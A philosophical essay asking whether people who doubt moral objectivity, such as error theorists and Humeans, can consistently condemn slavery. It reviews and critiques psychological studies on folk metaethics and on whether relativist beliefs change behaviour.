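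The elimination is also too hasty, because people can be much surer that slavery is wrong than they are about what sort of truth this is. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* offers a simple test, on which anyone who thinks that torturing infants for fun is wrong, and would be wrong even if everyone else disagreed, is a moral realist. But Blackburn passes this test, as he passes Enoch's, and so does a Humean who judges other worlds by our responses. The same post mentions dinosaurs that had their throats torn out long before anyone had a moral opinion. Their agony was surely bad, but a Humean can say so too, because she is judging it now.

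### If "slavery is wrong" is false

Error theorists cannot use any of these replies, because they think that "slavery is wrong" claims an objective truth and that there are no objective moral truths. They also can't simply say that all moral sentences are false, since "slavery is wrong" and "slavery is not wrong" can't both be false. Berker mentions in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* that philosophers have defined the view in several ways, and that some apply it only to simple positive claims.

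On that version, the error theorist has to agree that slavery is not wrong. He will add that this doesn't make it permissible, just as the number seven is unmarried but not a bachelor. Dworkin would not have accepted this reply, because he argued in *Justice for Hedgehogs* that people who think nothing is ever the right thing to do are making a value judgment like any other.

If the woman who condemns slavery became convinced of error theory, she could abandon moral language. She could still say that slavery causes enormous misery, that the masters keep it going by force, and that she hates it and will help to end it. She could also answer planters who claimed a right to their property, since she would think that nobody has such a moral right. But she could no longer say that a planter wronged the people he owned, or owed them anything.

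Richard Joyce suggests that someone who doesn't believe moral claims could keep moral talk as a useful fiction. He thinks that moral thoughts help us resist temptation. If she has given up sugar because she hates slavery, she may waver when someone offers her a pudding, and tell herself that one slice makes no difference. The thought that it would be wrong stops her from bargaining with herself, and Joyce thinks she can use it without believing it, much as we can become absorbed in a novel. But if somebody seriously asks her whether slavery is wrong, she has to say that it isn't. She is still hostile to slavery, but she no longer has a moral opinion about it. A thought she knows to be fictional might also be too weak to stop her when the temptation is strong.

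Jonas Olson, who reads Hume as allowing moral beliefs, thinks error theorists can go on having them. He suggests they accept the theory while doing philosophy and let their ordinary moral beliefs return afterwards, much as a man may know his watch is ten minutes fast and still believe what it shows as he runs for a train. On this proposal, the woman really believes slavery is wrong, except when she is thinking about metaethics. She avoids contradicting herself at any one moment, but her beliefs at different times are inconsistent. It is also uncertain whether she could keep the two sets of beliefs apart during a long campaign against slavery, when opponents would repeatedly ask her to justify her view.

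Mackie thought that first-order morality could continue much as before, and scholars now disagree about whether he was an error theorist in the modern sense. Berker argues that he was not any kind of moral nihilist. According to Lossau's *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, several recent interpreters think that for Mackie an appeal to objective value is typically only part of what a moral statement means. If so, people could drop that part and keep the rest. Kalf's *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory* (2018) also discusses reforming our moral concepts in response to the error Mackie identified.

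After such a reform, "slavery is wrong" might mean that slavery violates standards we accept. The woman could consistently believe this while denying that it is objectively true. But she would have to say whose standards she meant, because the planters of Jamaica accepted standards that allowed slavery.

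## Do people who doubt moral objectivity condemn wrongs less?

Hume, Ayer and Mackie all thought their theories of morality need make little difference to how people judge and act. Even if a person can consistently deny that morality is objective and still condemn cruelty, people may not do so in practice. Psychologists have studied this by asking people whether their moral opinions are objectively true, and by nudging people towards or away from that belief to see whether they behave differently.

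### Do people think their moral opinions are objectively true?

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, presented people with statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. One ethical statement was that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is bad, and one conventional statement was that wearing pyjamas to a seminar is wrong. Participants said whether each statement was true, false, or "an opinion or attitude". Later they considered someone who disagreed with them, and said whether the other person was mistaken, they themselves were mistaken, or neither had to be. Goodwin and Darley counted people as more objectivist if they called a statement true or false, or thought someone must be mistaken.

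According to the philosopher Beebe's summary, Goodwin and Darley's participants treated ethical statements as more objective than conventions or tastes, and almost as objective as scientific claims. But their answers varied widely between moral issues. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) report in *Signaling (in)tolerance* that 83 percent of the participants gave an objectivist answer about robbery and only 17 percent did about euthanasia.

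In 2012 Goodwin and Darley found that people were more objectivist about an issue when they thought most others agreed with them. When the researchers raised the apparent level of agreement, objectivist answers became more common. This is odd, because the number of people who accept a claim has no obvious bearing on whether it is objectively true. If planters in Jamaica thought the same way, living among other slaveholders would have made them surer that slavery was objectively acceptable.

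Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo, in *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, asked 384 Americans about slavery, votes for women and same-sex marriage. Nearly all were glad that slavery had ended, rating "The demise of slavery was a good thing" an average of 6.70 on a scale from 1 (definitely disagree) to 7 (definitely agree). They also rated the statement that slavery is not morally wrong on a scale from 1 (best described as true or false) to 7 (best described as an opinion). The average was 3.71, just on the objectivist side of the midpoint.

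The answers behind that average were split. Their standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was 2.58, and on this scale it could not have been much more than 3. So a large number of participants must have answered near one end or the other.

The people who called it an opinion did not condemn slavery much less. The highest possible score was 7, so an average of 6.70 means that any half of the participants averaged at least 6.4, including the half who leaned most towards "opinion". It is easy to be glad today that slavery has ended, so we can't tell from this whether the same people would have opposed slavery when doing so required sacrifice. But many of them evidently condemned it without thinking that its wrongness was a matter of true or false.

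Uttich and colleagues also described a friend who thinks slavery is wrong and someone who thinks it isn't, and asked participants how far they agreed that at least one of them must be wrong. In one version the defender of slavery was Allison, a student from the participant's own town. In the other it was Jessica, who lived in eighteenth-century America, where most people accepted slavery. Agreement averaged 4.99 out of 7 for slavery. Across all three issues, participants were only slightly more lenient towards someone from the past, with average agreement of 4.62, compared with 4.84 for someone from the present.

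### Do the questions measure what they are meant to?

The two measures in this study were only weakly correlated (0.27). Many people must have called a moral claim an opinion while thinking that anyone who disagreed was wrong, or called it a fact while thinking that someone who disagreed might not be wrong. People may have muddled views about objectivity, or they may have understood the questions differently from the psychologists.

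Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, argued for the second possibility, pointing out that the research assumes participants interpret the questions as researchers intend. Someone may call "slavery is not wrong" an opinion because some people believe it, and still consider it false. Someone else may say that Jessica needn't be wrong because he is reluctant to blame her. Moss and Bush later met the problem themselves in a supplementary study for their 2025 paper. Participants read about people who said explicitly that their view of moral disagreement applied to all moral issues, yet 42 percent thought that at least one of these people meant only some issues.

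Researchers have tried to write better questions. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, designed a new survey to address such worries, and most of their participants denied that morality is objective. Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra (2022), in *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, tested belief in objectivity indirectly. People who believe in objective moral truths should also believe that we can get closer to those truths, know them and be mistaken about them. The researchers asked 193 people about statements such as "Selling children on the internet is morally wrong". For each one, participants could say that progress, knowledge or error was possible objectively, possible only from the perspective of a person or culture, or not possible at all. The table gives the percentage of answers in the first category.

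| Subject of the statement | Progress | Knowledge | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 34 | 33 | 28 |
| Social conventions | 30 | 33 | 28 |
| Personal preferences | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| Science | 54 | 68 | 46 |

Another 216 people answered the same questions about each subject in general, including morality and science. They gave objective answers more often, but still far less often for morality (45 to 48 percent) than for science (78 to 84 percent).

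The figures for science in the table are suspiciously low. The scientific statements were that the earth is flat, that Boston is farther north than Miami, and that the formula for water is H2O. Hardly anyone can doubt that a person could be objectively wrong about whether Boston is north of Miami, yet fewer than half of the answers about error treated the scientific statements as objective. Many participants probably misunderstood the options for science, and they may have misunderstood them for morality too. The comparison between subject areas is more trustworthy than the percentages, and it suggests that people treat many moral claims more like conventions than like geography.

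Even a question that everybody understood might not separate moral realists from their opponents. Blackburn, one of those opponents, thinks that defenders of slavery are mistaken and that slavery would be wrong whatever anyone believed, so most of these surveys would count him as an objectivist.

David Brink argued in 1989 that ordinary moral thinking takes morality to be objective, and that this gives us reason to accept moral realism unless there are powerful objections to it. If ordinary people are as divided on whether morality is objective as these results suggest, realists cannot rely on this argument. But the division is not much evidence against realism either, since people have been divided about many things that turned out to be objectively true.

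### Does doubt make people behave worse?

In *Exposure to moral relativism compromises moral behavior*, Rai and Holyoak (2013) had some people read a relativist argument for tolerating female genital mutilation and others read an absolutist argument against it. Those who read the relativist argument were more likely to cheat to win a raffle than either the other readers or a control group. In another experiment, people who read an absolutist definition of morality were less willing to commit petty theft than people who read a relativist one.

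The raffle experiment may not show that relativism corrupts people, because the participants read both a theory about the nature of morality and an argument that we should tolerate a cruel practice. That argument makes a moral claim, which many people who doubt moral objectivity reject. The argument for tolerance, rather than the theory, may have loosened the participants' standards. A better test of Hume's theory would present someone who traces morality to feeling and still condemns the practice.

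Young and Durwin (2012), in *Moral realism as moral motivation*, tested whether a reminder of moral realism makes people more generous. Durwin collected donations for a children's charity near subway stations in Boston, and 138 people stopped to talk to him. He asked some of them whether they agreed that certain things are simply right or wrong, wherever a person comes from. He asked others whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so there are no absolute right answers to moral questions. He asked the rest neither question. People asked the realist question were twice as likely to donate as those in either other group.

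The realist question seems to have encouraged people to give, but the anti-realist question made no detectable difference. People who had just agreed that there are no absolute right answers gave as often as people who had not been asked about it.

The same thing happened online, where 191 people said how much of $20 they would give to a charity of their choice, though they didn't actually give any money. They averaged $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after an anti-realist one and $6.17 after a question about online studies. The last two amounts did not differ significantly. The realist question mainly increased the number of people who said they would give the full $20. A smaller share said they would give anything at all after the realist question (59 of 74) than after the anti-realist one (52 of 58), but this difference could easily be chance.

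Almost nobody disagreed with the question they heard. Only one person in Boston did, and five of the 200 who took part online. So these experiments did not compare realists with anti-realists, and a single question is unlikely to have changed anyone's philosophy. It probably just brought one thought to mind for a few minutes. The realist question was also about whether some things are wrong everywhere, not whether they are objectively wrong, so a Humean who condemns slavery in Rome as well as in Jamaica can say yes to it.

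Experiments of this type also call for caution. Young and Durwin cited earlier work in which people cheated less after recalling the Ten Commandments. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*, 19 laboratories later repeated that experiment with 4,674 participants and could not reproduce the result. Young and Durwin found the same pattern when canvassers who didn't know the hypothesis asked the questions in Boston. But there seems to have been no replication of their work or Rai and Holyoak's on a comparable scale, so the evidence that beliefs about objectivity affect conduct is thin.

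### What other people make of it

Giving to charity and cheating in a raffle are also rather far from condemning a planter. Goodwin and Darley's 2012 study is more relevant to condemnation. When participants took a disputed claim to be objective, they judged people who disagreed with them about it as less moral and found it harder to imagine dealing with them. This held even when the researchers allowed for how strongly participants held the opinion. So people who doubt objectivity may be somewhat gentler with a defender of slavery, even if they are just as opposed to slavery. But the causation could also run the other way, since someone who can't stand a disagreement may be more inclined to say there is only one right answer.

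Moss and colleagues have since studied how people judge someone who takes a position on moral objectivity. They think that saying "each can be correct according to their own moral standards" partly signals that the speaker will tolerate disagreement. In one study, 210 Americans judged a man called John. About half read that he had said this about morality in general, and the rest read that he had said there can be only one correct answer. The first group rated him kinder, more tolerant and better company than the second group did. In a second study, 200 people rated both types of speaker and considered the objectivist more serious about morality.

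The results changed when speakers discussed particular moral issues. The researchers had 440 people judge speakers who agreed or disagreed with them on issues from a list of 44. People thought better of a relativist when the speaker disagreed with them, but thought better of an objectivist's character when the speaker agreed. The issues on which objectivists gained most included racial discrimination and opening fire on a crowd. An abolitionist who said that slavery is wrong but that planters are correct by their own standards would therefore probably lose some respect among other abolitionists.

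She would lose it for being a relativist, but someone can deny that slavery is objectively wrong without being one. An expressivist doesn't think the planter is correct by any standard worth having, and can say so. Moss and colleagues did not test how people react to that position, which is harder to state in one sentence.

Their work gives another reason to be wary of surveys on objectivity. In a further study, 352 people chose the answers they thought would impress someone else. They chose more relativist answers to impress someone who disagreed with them, and fewer to impress someone who agreed. If people ordinarily answer with an audience in mind, surveys may measure how tolerant they want to seem. But when the researchers told some of 1,094 people that another participant would see and judge their answers, it made no difference. Either these participants did not care what a stranger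 thought, or reputation matters less than the theory implies.

### Philosophers who reject realism

Unlike most people, philosophers have had to work out a view about moral objectivity. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) describe their 2020 survey of English-speaking philosophers, which had 1,785 respondents and 100 questions. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62 percent of the 1,719 who answered the question about moral realism accepted or leaned towards it, and 26 percent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. On moral judgment, 69 percent favoured cognitivism and 21 percent non-cognitivism.

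About 450 philosophers in this survey leaned towards moral anti-realism. It would be astonishing if many of them were indifferent to slavery. Young and Durwin mention that some researchers who have observed ethicists with different views on the nature of morality suspect that those views don't affect conduct.

These philosophers are good evidence that a person can sincerely condemn slavery while doubting that its wrongness is objective. Their doubt apparently does little harm to their conduct, though it may lose them some standing with their allies. These findings don't settle whether they are entitled to condemn slavery, since an error theorist can accept every finding and reply that people often hold inconsistent opinions without noticing. Nor can a realist refute Hume by showing that belief in objective truth makes people more generous, because a belief can have that effect without being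 true.
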